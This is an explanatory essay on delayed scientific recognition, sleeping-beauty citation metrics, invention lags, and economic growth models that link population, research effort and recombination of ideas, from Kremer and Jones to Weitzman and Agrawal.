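Stent gave a similar explanation for the late recognition of Mendel's work. In 1866 biologists knew of nothing in anatomy that corresponded to separate hereditary units, and they were unused to statistics. By 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide, and statistical methods had become common.

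If this is right, Mendel is weaker evidence for the importance of exceptional individuals than he first appears. He may have been the only person able to make his discovery in 1866, but nobody could build on it until others were able to make it too, so genetics would have begun at about the same time without him.

The claim that nobody could have built on such work is disputable. In an unpublished reply to Stent, Joshua Lederberg called the prematurity of Avery's discovery "alleged", and he had a personal reason to doubt it. As a student he heard of Avery's result, read the paper promptly, and became more interested in whether bacteria have genes that they can exchange. By 1946 he had shown that they do. Schmalhausen's thesis raises the same doubt about Mendel. Somebody with an unusual background may be able to use a discovery that most specialists cannot connect with what they know.

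Neglect can also be reasonable. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces between 1914 and 1916. He had strong experimental evidence, but leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous because it conflicted with the electrical account of matter accepted at the time. Other chemists rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi still defended the people who had rejected it. He thought that scientists could not work together at all unless they presumed evidence against their accepted view to be wrong. Stent's own example, from 1972, was the claim that an animal can acquire another's memories through an injection of tissue extract. Few neurophysiologists bothered to check it. The experiments proved hard to repeat, so the same presumption that delayed Polanyi's theory saved them from wasting years on this claim.

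Stent's second argument concerned discoveries that people accept immediately. Chargaff had written that in science "What A does today, B or C or D could surely do tomorrow." Stent's example was the double helix, the structure of DNA that James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. He knew the people then working on the problem, and thought that without Watson and Crick the answer would have come in pieces over many months or years. One person might have found that there are two strands, another how they bond, and another how the molecule copies itself, while others published wrong structures. This resembles Merton's view that replacing a genius takes a considerable array of other scientists, though Stent thereby conceded that the others would have found the structure fairly soon.

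### Discoveries that could have come earlier

Lederberg and the sociologist Zuckerman called discoveries "postmature" when scientists are surprised that they came so late. Such a discovery must have been technically achievable earlier, and scientists then must have been able to understand it and see why it mattered.

Zuckerman and Lederberg examined why gene exchange in bacteria, which Lederberg himself discovered with Edward Tatum in 1946, was not found sooner. In 1875 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn had named bacteria "fission fungi" because he believed they reproduce only by splitting. Bacteriologists then learned from Robert Koch's method of growing pure cultures to treat any variation as contamination. Most of them worked on disease and had little interest in how bacteria reproduce, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could see. Zuckerman and Lederberg conclude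 that the experiment was feasible in principle 38 years earlier, by 1908, when a researcher used drug resistance to mark strains.

Better communication might have shortened the delay, but probably would not have been enough. Martinus Beijerinck in Delft knew both bacteria and plant genetics, and according to one account in Brannigan, he sent de Vries a copy of Mendel's paper. Yet he too accepted that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and never looked for genetic exchange. A professional might sensibly have avoided the problem, but Lederberg was a medical student with no research career to lose. Later work showed that the 1946 technique would have detected exchange in only about 5 per cent of strains of the species he used. But Tatum had become interested in the problem independently, so by the 1940s someone else would probably have made the discovery without Lederberg.

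A discoverer helped to write this account, so it may be biased. Calling a discovery late also means guessing what people could have done earlier, whereas the neglect of a published paper leaves a record.

### Sleeping beauties

Researchers can use citations to look for neglect in large numbers of papers. In 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan introduced the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes nearly uncited for years and is then cited heavily. He measured the length of the sleep, the average number of citations during it, and the number in the four years after it. The number of sleeping beauties depends on the thresholds chosen for these measures. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which uses a later version of his method, a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

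Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a measure without thresholds, the beauty coefficient. Let c_t be the number of citations that a paper receives in year t after publication, t_m the year in which it receives the most, and c_m that maximum. Then

B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = t_m, of [(c_m − c_0) × t / t_m + c_0 − c_t] / max(1, c_t)

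The first part of the bracket is a straight line from a paper's citations in the year it was published to its citations in the year it was cited most. For each year, we subtract the actual citations from the line's value and divide the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none.

Suppose a paper's yearly citations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The line passes through 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the differences are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 0, and B is 15. If the citations are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, the differences are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0. Dividing each by the citations in that year gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, so B is only 6. A paper whose citations rise by the same amount each year scores zero. If nobody cites a paper before its peak year, the formula reduces to c_m × (t_m − 1) / 2, so both a longer delay and a higher peak raise the score.

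Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a citation database covering most fields, and 385,000 in physics journals. Five of their 15 highest-scoring papers in the larger set were:

| Paper | Published | Awakened | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
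| Patterson on measuring particle size with X-rays | 1939 | 2004 | 5,923 |
| Pearson on lines and planes of closest fit | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

They found no value of B that separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Most papers score low, and the number with higher scores declines smoothly across several orders of magnitude. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) had also described a continuous range from mild to extreme cases.

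Chance explains some late recognition. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references partly at random, and one simulated paper goes almost unnoticed for ten years before becoming popular, although it has no hidden merit. But chance does not easily explain the longest delays. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among the physics papers, no paper scored above 30. A model in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have also gave a much narrower range of scores than real papers have.

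Researchers may know of a paper even if few cite it. Niels Bohr published a reply to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen within months of their paper. Einstein was already famous, so an author's obscurity does not explain every long delay in recognition.

The main evidence that poor connections between fields delay recognition is that, among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Perhaps the citing disciplines could have used the papers much earlier but did not know about them.

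However, two papers that Ke and colleagues examine closely suggest a different explanation, which is that the interest that revived them hardly existed earlier. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went nearly unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using his data to test methods of finding groups. Introducing the study to other fields in 1977 would not have helped much, because network science had yet to take shape. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index became popular around 2000, when scientists were arguing about the use of citations to judge research. Similarly, the paper on graphitic oxide rose to prominence after graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, was isolated in 2004 and chemists wanted the oxide as a starting material.

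### Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge

Sometimes two ideas are both in print long before anyone connects them. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) adapts the beauty coefficient to pairs of papers that later authors cite together, and reports 1,196 pairs with long delays. Citing two papers together shows that someone thought both relevant to one piece of work, but not necessarily that they combined the papers' ideas.

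Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a clearer case in 1986. He argued that knowledge can be public and yet undiscovered if one set of papers shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and nobody has read both. In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow painfully. Medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson, who was not a physician, read both sets of papers and suggested that fish oil might help the patients. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it delayed attacks in people with the primary form of the disease, but not in those whose attacks were caused by another illness.

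Like the maser, Swanson's example suggests that connections between people matter, but not that the number of people does. More researchers in either field would have made little difference if they had read only their own journals, and one person was enough to make the link. AI systems have lately found forgotten results through a similar search. Nobody knows how much undiscovered knowledge of this kind exists, because we can't infer from a successful example how many plausible links turn out to be worthless.

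### How long inventions wait

For inventions, the comparable question is how long people took to make something after it became possible. Crawford (2022), who has asked this about the bicycle and the cotton gin, points out that a delay needs explaining only if it is abnormally long. An invention will not appear until it is technically possible and has a market, so the delay should be counted from when both conditions hold.

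In 2026 Brian Potter tried to estimate such waits for 166 inventions in his newsletter *Construction Physics*. About 90 per cent of them appeared within 50 years of the date when several teams could readily have made them. But 30 of the inventions, or 18 per cent, had an average gap of more than 100 years when measured from the earliest plausible date. Both findings can hold because a device that one exceptionally determined person could barely have built in 1750 might not have been easy for several workshops to build until 1850.

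The dates are a language model's estimates, which limits what one can conclude from them. The model learned from histories written by people who knew when each invention appeared, and these often describe the last missing part as arriving shortly beforehand, which would make waits look shorter than they were. The model might also have left out a basic requirement, such as cheap steel or accurate screws, which would make waits look longer.

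Even if the estimates are accurate, they support inevitability only in a loose sense. A fifty-year delay is longer than most careers, and many people would have lived without the invention in the meantime.

The remedy for a delay depends on its cause. If the parts exist but the people who hold them never meet, better communication can shorten the wait, and so can one person who reads widely. Fish oil is the best example, and the maser partly fits, since wartime radar work brought its two parts together. If a tool or a use is missing, neither remedy will help much until someone supplies it. Graphitic oxide and Zachary's network are examples, as is Mendel's work if Stent was right. The very long delays in citation data seem to be due more to missing uses than to a lack of contact between people, though that judgement rests on a few cases that researchers have examined individually.

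Potter's list, like the lists of multiples, leaves out Simonton's nulltons. A device that people could have built in 1900 but still have not thought of would have a longer delay than nearly anything on the list.

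## Population size and long-run technological growth, 1990 to 2022

Lists of multiples and neglected papers can't settle whether larger populations invent more, because that depends on rates. Economists came to the question through an unusual property of ideas called nonrivalry. Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A firm that wants to give a million workers a computer each needs a million computers. But a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of the workers to use it at the same time. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built nonrivalry into a theory of growth, and he later won a Nobel prize for it.

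Nonrivalry gives large populations an advantage. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and everyone can benefit from what any one person invents. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

### Kremer's model of a million years

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this reasoning with Malthus's view that technology limits how many people the land can feed. His simplest model has two steps. First, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so

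growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is the population and g is research productivity per person. Second, people multiply until income per person falls to a level at which births only just replace deaths. Better technology then produces more people, not richer ones. If s is the share of output that goes to land, population grows at 1/s times the rate of technology, so

growth rate of population = (g / s) × p

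Under ordinary exponential growth the growth rate stays constant, but here it doubles whenever the population doubles. Taken literally, the formula makes the population infinite at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two other engineers fitted a similar curve and, presumably as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids this because population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and people have fewer children once they are rich.

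He compared the model with estimates of world population going back a million years. These are some of them:

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
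| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with yearly population growth about half a percentage point higher. The oldest population figures are guesses from archaeology, but Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern, because underestimating the population in one period makes the growth that follows look faster.

A more serious worry is that technology might speed up by itself, because each invention makes others easier, and that population growth is only a result. Kremer calculated that, to match the historical record without any effect from population, technology's growth rate would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology doubled after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate. This rules out a process of constant strength, but not one that was strong in the past and has since weakened.

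His better evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut land bridges and separated several populations for about ten thousand years. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the largest region should have had the most inventors and advanced fastest. Land area suits this comparison because later inventions could not have caused it.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
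|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia, and then Tasmania, whose small toolkit became a standard case in later models of cultural evolution. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer notes that the probability of four regions falling into the right order by chance is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

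These odds overstate the evidence because they assume that land area could matter only through population. A larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, and more varied climates. The model also predicts population densities less well than it predicts their ranking. Its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the one in Kremer's source. Kremer attributes the gap partly to poor data and partly, perhaps, to the simplicity of his equations.

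Nobody in Kremer's model combines ideas or learns from particular people, so it bears only on the population claim.

### Large populations that stagnated

China and India are the obvious counterexamples. In Kremer's data, China had 225 million people in 1750 and India had 175 million, compared with 140 million in Europe, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. China's population also did not grow between AD 1, when it was 53 million, and 800, when it was 50 million.

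A populous society could be poor and still fit the model. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which technology and population both rose while living standards hardly changed, as Malthus's assumption implies. To test the model, we therefore have to ask whether populous societies were slow to invent.

Kremer's first reply is that ideas cross borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because it is better at using technology that others invented. This explains why large countries need not be rich, but not why they would invent less than small ones.

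Kremer suggests that research productivity rises with income. If a population grows for some reason other than better technology, people become poorer and each of them may invent less. With land's share of output at one third, total invention would fall only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. A crowded, poor country could therefore invent less than a smaller, rich one, but only if income had a very strong effect. Kremer still expects a larger population to increase invention over long periods, because in his model population grows in response to better technology, without making people poorer.

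He also thinks that wars, epidemics and bad institutions average out over time, but this can take a long time. Starting from 170 million people in AD 1, his fitted relationship predicts a world population of about 590 million in 800, when the actual figure was 220 million. When he analysed China separately from 200 BC to 1975, growth rose with population, but population accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation. His theory may describe the world over tens of thousands of years, but it is a poor guide to which society will invent more in a given century.

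### More researchers, but no faster growth

Modern data created a different problem for the theory. In Romer's model and others like it, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number should permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995) tested this prediction against historical data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, their number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987.

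Economic growth did not speed up as research expanded. American output per person grew by 1.81 per cent a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75 per cent from 1929 to 1987. A trend line fitted to the first period alone would have predicted the 1987 level to within about 5 per cent. Productivity growth after the war had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and declined in France and Japan. Jones considered whether ideas from abroad could explain the mismatch, but research had expanded in all four countries, so treating them as one economy would not remove it.

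His solution was to let progress become harder as technology advances. In the notation of his later review, the equation is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by how productive it makes people. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent β is the rate at which further percentage improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the Poisson formula for multiples, allows for duplication of effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by only about 1.4.

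We can get a rough idea of λ from Price's apple tree. With 1,000 men and 1,000 apples, 1 per cent more men would find about 0.58 per cent more different apples, so λ would be about 0.58. With 2,000 men and the same number of apples, it would fall to about 0.31. But the economist Simon Kuznets argued that people in larger populations have more intellectual contact and can specialise more, which would raise λ, possibly above 1. The exponent therefore combines the benefits of contact with the effort lost to duplication, and we can't work out the size of either from an estimate of λ alone.

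Duplication alone can't explain Jones's data. If λ were 0.5 and β were zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find, a fivefold increase in researchers would still have more than doubled the growth rate.

To find long-run growth, suppose that A grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, which means that the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). L^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of L, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

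long-run growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of L) / β

Steady technological growth thus requires a steadily growing number of researchers. Since the share of people who do research can't rise forever, steady growth eventually requires a growing population. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the economy, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the simplest versions take as given.

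### What a tenfold jump would do

Suppose the number of researchers, L, suddenly becomes ten times as large and then grows at its old rate. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology, A, was growing by 1 per cent a year before the jump, its growth rises at once to 10 per cent a year. Growth then falls back towards 1 per cent because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. On the long-run path A is proportional to L^(λ/β), so technology ends up 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as high as it would have been without the jump.

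| Years after the jump | Yearly growth | Technology relative to no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.05% | 2.12 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.15 |

This one-time gain equals about 77 years of progress at the old rate, and nearly half the distance to the final level comes in the first decade. Another tenfold increase would multiply technology by 2.15 again, but the growth rate would rise permanently only if the number of researchers permanently grew faster.

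More able researchers would have a similar effect. If we measure L by the work that researchers do, one who does the work of ten counts as ten, so the equation can apply whether or not progress depends on exceptional people. Jones doubts that rising ability could replace rising numbers indefinitely. Each year of schooling might make a researcher 5 per cent more productive, but lifespan limits the years of schooling, so education can raise the level of technology but cannot sustain its growth.

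### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The size of the jump's effect depends on β, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) set out to measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treated growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. If β is zero, research productivity should stay constant. They tested whether it had by comparing growth with research effort, first for the whole American economy and then for particular products and firms.

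Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip density grew steadily, by about 35 per cent a year, from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Density doubled about 20 times between 1971 and 2010, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. If λ is 1, β is therefore roughly 4/20, or 0.2.

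Chips have the lowest β of the cases studied. In Jones's summary of the results, β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Bloom and colleagues also studied cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and data from individual firms, and found declining research productivity essentially everywhere.

*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young, 1995) provided another possible explanation for Jones's 1995 findings. It showed that a larger market could lead to more kinds of products, each needing its own research. Total research would then rise without speeding up progress on any one product. The product studies matter because this can't explain why improving the same product, such as a computer chip, took 18 times as many people.

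Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether Bloom and colleagues' measure is the right benchmark for "harder". The choice of measure matters a great deal for chips, because a doubling in 2010 added hundreds of thousands of times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. Each researcher was therefore adding far more transistors than before, although a smaller percentage. The finding is stronger for the whole economy because, with β at 3, even improvements of a fixed absolute size become harder to achieve.

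The count of researchers is less certain. Jones thinks official figures probably miss a lot of research, including much of the work of starting new firms. If statisticians have become better at counting research, its true growth has been slower than it appears and β is lower. When growth is steady, the data fix the ratio of λ to β, and the long-run effect of a jump depends only on that ratio, so assuming that λ is 1 does not change the estimated long-run effect. A lower λ would mainly make the gain arrive more slowly.

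Kremer's figures imply a very different ratio. In a rough calculation, he assumed that research effort grows with population, at 1 per cent a year, while productivity grows at 2 per cent. He combined these rates with the historical record to get a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6. With these values, a tenfold increase in researchers would eventually raise technology 100-fold rather than 2.15-fold. Bloom and colleagues' estimate is more credible for modern economies because they measured research effort directly, and research effort has grown much faster than population.

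However, their estimate is hard to reconcile with Kremer's prehistory. In his model, the growth rate of population varies with p^(λ − sβ). With λ at 1, β at 3 and land's share, s, at one third, the exponent is zero, so population growth would never have accelerated. If land's share is only a tenth, the exponent is 0.7, which is closer to the roughly 1 that the record suggests. Either land mattered less than Kremer's simplest version assumes, or ideas became harder to find more slowly in the past.

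### Shrinking populations

Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in American output per person since the 1950s. A rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 points, and the rest came from longer education, more people in work and better use of talent. These other factors all have limits. If they stopped changing while the labour force kept growing by 1 per cent a year, growth in living standards would eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent a year.

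Populations may not keep growing at all. In 2015–2020 women in high-income countries had an average of 1.7 children, below the 2.1 or so that keep a population stable. If the number of researchers declines at a steady yearly rate η, and technology is now growing at rate g₀, solving the equation gives an upper limit:

highest possible A / present A = (1 + β × g₀ / (λ × η))^(1/β)

With g₀ and η both at 1 per cent, λ at 1 and β at 3, the limit is 4^(1/3), or about 1.59 times the present level of technology. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. Living standards stagnate even if ideas don't get harder to find. With β at zero, the limit is about 2.7 times the present level, because the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite.

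A smaller population can still do more research for a long time if more of its members become researchers. Jones counts fewer than 10 million researchers among more than 7 billion people. He thinks the number could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which would eventually raise incomes by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. More women could also become researchers, as they made up less than 3 per cent of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 per cent in 2016. Jones also considers artificial intelligence as a substitute for human researchers, in which case research would no longer depend on the number of people.

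## Growth models in which new ideas combine old ones, 1998 to 2023

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued early in the twentieth century that new combinations of existing things drive economic development, as Teng notes in a paper on recombination and growth. Between the wars, the historian Abbott Payson Usher and the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan also described inventions as assemblies of older parts. Romer's and Kremer's growth models left out this process of combination.

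### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a model in which economic growth comes from combining existing ideas. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. If people combine ideas two at a time, A ideas make A × (A − 1) / 2 pairs, so a tenfold increase in ideas, from 100 to 1,000, increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500. Each pair that works becomes a new idea that can be combined with the rest.

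*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, illustrates what follows. In the essay's example, 1 per cent of pairs work, each test costs $1 million, and researchers begin with 100 ideas and test every new pair in each period. If we round down, the numbers are:

| Period | Ideas | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
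| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

American output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, so the United States could have tested every pair in period 5 for less than a tenth of its output. Testing every pair in period 6 would have cost more than seven times its output. From then on, the budget for testing, rather than the supply of combinations, limits growth.

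Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the mechanism as a formula. Let H be the number of untested combinations, R the total spending on research, and π the chance that a combination works, which depends on how much researchers spend on it. Then

new ideas = H × π(R / H)

As H grows, spending per combination, R / H, falls towards zero. At very low spending, the chance of success is roughly proportional to the amount spent, so π(R / H) is close to c × R / H for some constant c. Multiplying this by the H combinations gives about c × R new ideas, a number that no longer depends on H. If a million dollars buys a 1 per cent chance of success, for example, a trillion dollars buys about 10,000 new ideas, whether researchers are choosing among 153 million pairs or a thousand times as many. Ideas raise output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research, so the economy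 settles into growth at a constant rate.

Weitzman's model fits the steady growth of the past century but not the increasing amount of research needed to sustain it. In the model, a constant population can sustain growth forever, and spending a larger share of income on research permanently raises the growth rate. Jones's data from 1995 had already counted against that prediction.

In Tsur and Zemel's model, a society chooses how much to spend on research. They find that research is never worth paying for in a society with too little capital, so the society stagnates with its possible combinations of ideas untested. This is one way a populous society with plenty of knowledge might fail to invent much.

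Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) modelled people who combine or modify the goods around them at random and keep whatever turns out useful. In the model, combinations of three or four goods can also work, though less often than pairs. The result is a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution. They argue that a takeoff was certain to happen, though the model doesn't predict where or when.

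The shape of history is weak evidence for this account, because Kremer's model produces the same shape without any combination. Combining ideas also doesn't always lead to explosive growth. If we start the essay's example with 50 ideas instead of 100, the additions shrink from 12 to six, three, two and one, and then stop, leaving the society with 74 ideas. The number of ideas a society needs for explosive growth depends on the proportion of pairs that work.

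### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman, one of Koppl's co-authors, uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it. Once Oersted had shown that a current moves a compass needle, the electric telegraph was one step away for anyone who knew of his result. This is one reason why the discoveries in Price's apple analogy might become available to many people at once.

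*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how one discovery makes others possible. The model draws balls from an urn, and drawing a colour for the first time represents a novelty. After each draw, we return the ball with some extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, we also add balls of several colours that were not in the urn. Because each novelty adds new colours to draw, novelties tend to come in clusters.

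The balance between the two kinds of addition determines how fast novelties appear. Suppose we add four extra balls of the same colour after every draw, and three balls of new colours whenever a colour is drawn for the first time. The number of colours seen then grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws, so a hundred times as many draws yield about ten times as many colours. If new colours enter the urn faster than copies of old ones, the number seen grows in proportion to the number of draws.

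Real records show similar slowing. For example, the number of different words in a long text grows more slowly than the text itself, a pattern called Heaps' law. But a word that an author has not used before, or a song that a listener has not heard, may be new only to that person. This evidence therefore supports the model better as a description of how people explore than of how they invent.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) relates the urn to earlier models, including Herbert Simon's model of word frequencies, which describes the case where new possibilities open up quickly. The paper also says that "nobody knows what the adjacent possible space looks like". The urn's rules fix how many new colours each discovery adds, but for actual technology we have no way to count the new possibilities in advance.

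### The best of many recipes

In the models so far, an idea either works or doesn't. But the electric light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light, so *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) lets combinations differ in quality. Jones recalls that the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when Romer talked about their astronomical number at an early seminar.

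If a recipe can include or omit each of K ingredients, there are 2^K possible recipes, which is 1,024 for 10 ingredients and 1,048,576 for 20. Suppose each recipe's productivity is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe they have found. How productive will the best of N recipes be?

Take the exponential distribution, in which the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−x). The average recipe has a productivity of 1. The best of N recipes should lie near the level that only one recipe in N exceeds, so

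e^(−x) = 1/N, which gives x = ln N

The expected value of the best recipe is slightly higher, at about ln N + 0.58. It is 7.5 for a thousand recipes and 14.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much testing doesn't quite double the result. To roughly double it again, people would have to test about a trillion recipes.

If the number of recipes tested grew by a fixed percentage each year, the best one would improve by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. But when K ingredients give N = 2^K recipes, ln N equals K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from ten ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, and roughly doubles the productivity of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity in the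 long run.

Growth still depends on people, because in Jones's full model researchers add ingredients according to an equation like the semi-endogenous one.

### How much further search pays

The logarithm comes from the exponential distribution's thin upper tail, which means that outstanding recipes are extremely rare. In a Pareto distribution, which has a fatter tail, the chance that a recipe exceeds x falls only as a power of x, such as 1/x³. The lognormal distribution lies between the two. The following table gives the level that one recipe in N exceeds, which is a fair guide to the best of N:

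| Recipes tested (N) | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto (1/x³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 | 10 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 13.8 | 116 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 20.7 | 403 | 1,000 |

A thousand times as much search always makes the best recipe ten times as good under the Pareto distribution, but under the exponential distribution it always adds 6.9 to the best recipe's quality, which is a smaller and smaller percentage gain as that recipe improves.

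The shape of the distribution affects how much a successful search improves on the best existing recipe, but not how often search succeeds. Jones shows that, for any continuous distribution, the next recipe has about a 1/N chance of beating the best of N, just as today has a one in a thousand chance of being the hottest of a thousand comparable days. On average, a recipe that sets a new record beats the old one by 1 in the exponential case, however high the old record, and by 50 per cent in the Pareto case.

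In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum had shown that, with a Pareto tail, growth can be steady if the number of recipes tested grows by a constant percentage a year. If that number grew as fast as 2^K instead, growth would accelerate without limit under a Pareto or even a lognormal tail. With a normal distribution, productivity would grow half as fast as the number of ingredients. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has an even thinner tail, and with it the growth rate would fall to zero even with 2^K recipes.

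The same abundance of combinations can therefore lead to stagnation, steady growth or an explosion. Jones prefers thin tails because yearly counts of patents and academic papers have risen, whereas Kortum's model needs only a constant flow of valuable ideas. This evidence is indirect, because Jones infers the quality of untested combinations from the number of successful ones. Jones's model also implies that productivity differences between industries should fade over time. He accepts that they don't, and that explaining them would take a further theory.

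Jones's model also requires people to sort through the 2^K recipes that K ingredients can make, and 266 ingredients make about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. He replies that researchers can dismiss obviously bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, at once and spend time only on promising ones, as chess grandmasters consider only a few of the possible lines of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote that useless combinations never even occur to an inventor.

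Weitzman assumed the opposite, that testing each combination takes resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress in Jones's model would slow down if examining every recipe took resources, because the number of recipes needed grows faster than any supply of resources could. Poincaré's answer also gives exceptional individuals a possible role. If good inventors differ from others in which combinations occur to them, two people with the same ingredients could have very different chances of finding the best recipe.

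### Predicting which combinations will work

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2017), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl treat artificial intelligence as a tool for this kind of sorting. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose software predicts which molecules might make useful drugs, so chemists don't have to test them all.

In their model each researcher can draw on A^φ of the A ideas that exist, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher has access to 100 ideas out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows. A researcher's ideas make Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, and

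discoveries per researcher = b × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

where b is a constant and θ measures how well researchers can find the valuable combinations among a growing number of worthless ones. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes b × ln Z, the same logarithm as in Jones's exponential case.

Small changes in θ have large effects. If a researcher's accessible ideas increase from 100 to 200, their discoveries double when θ is zero and increase 33-fold when θ is 0.05.

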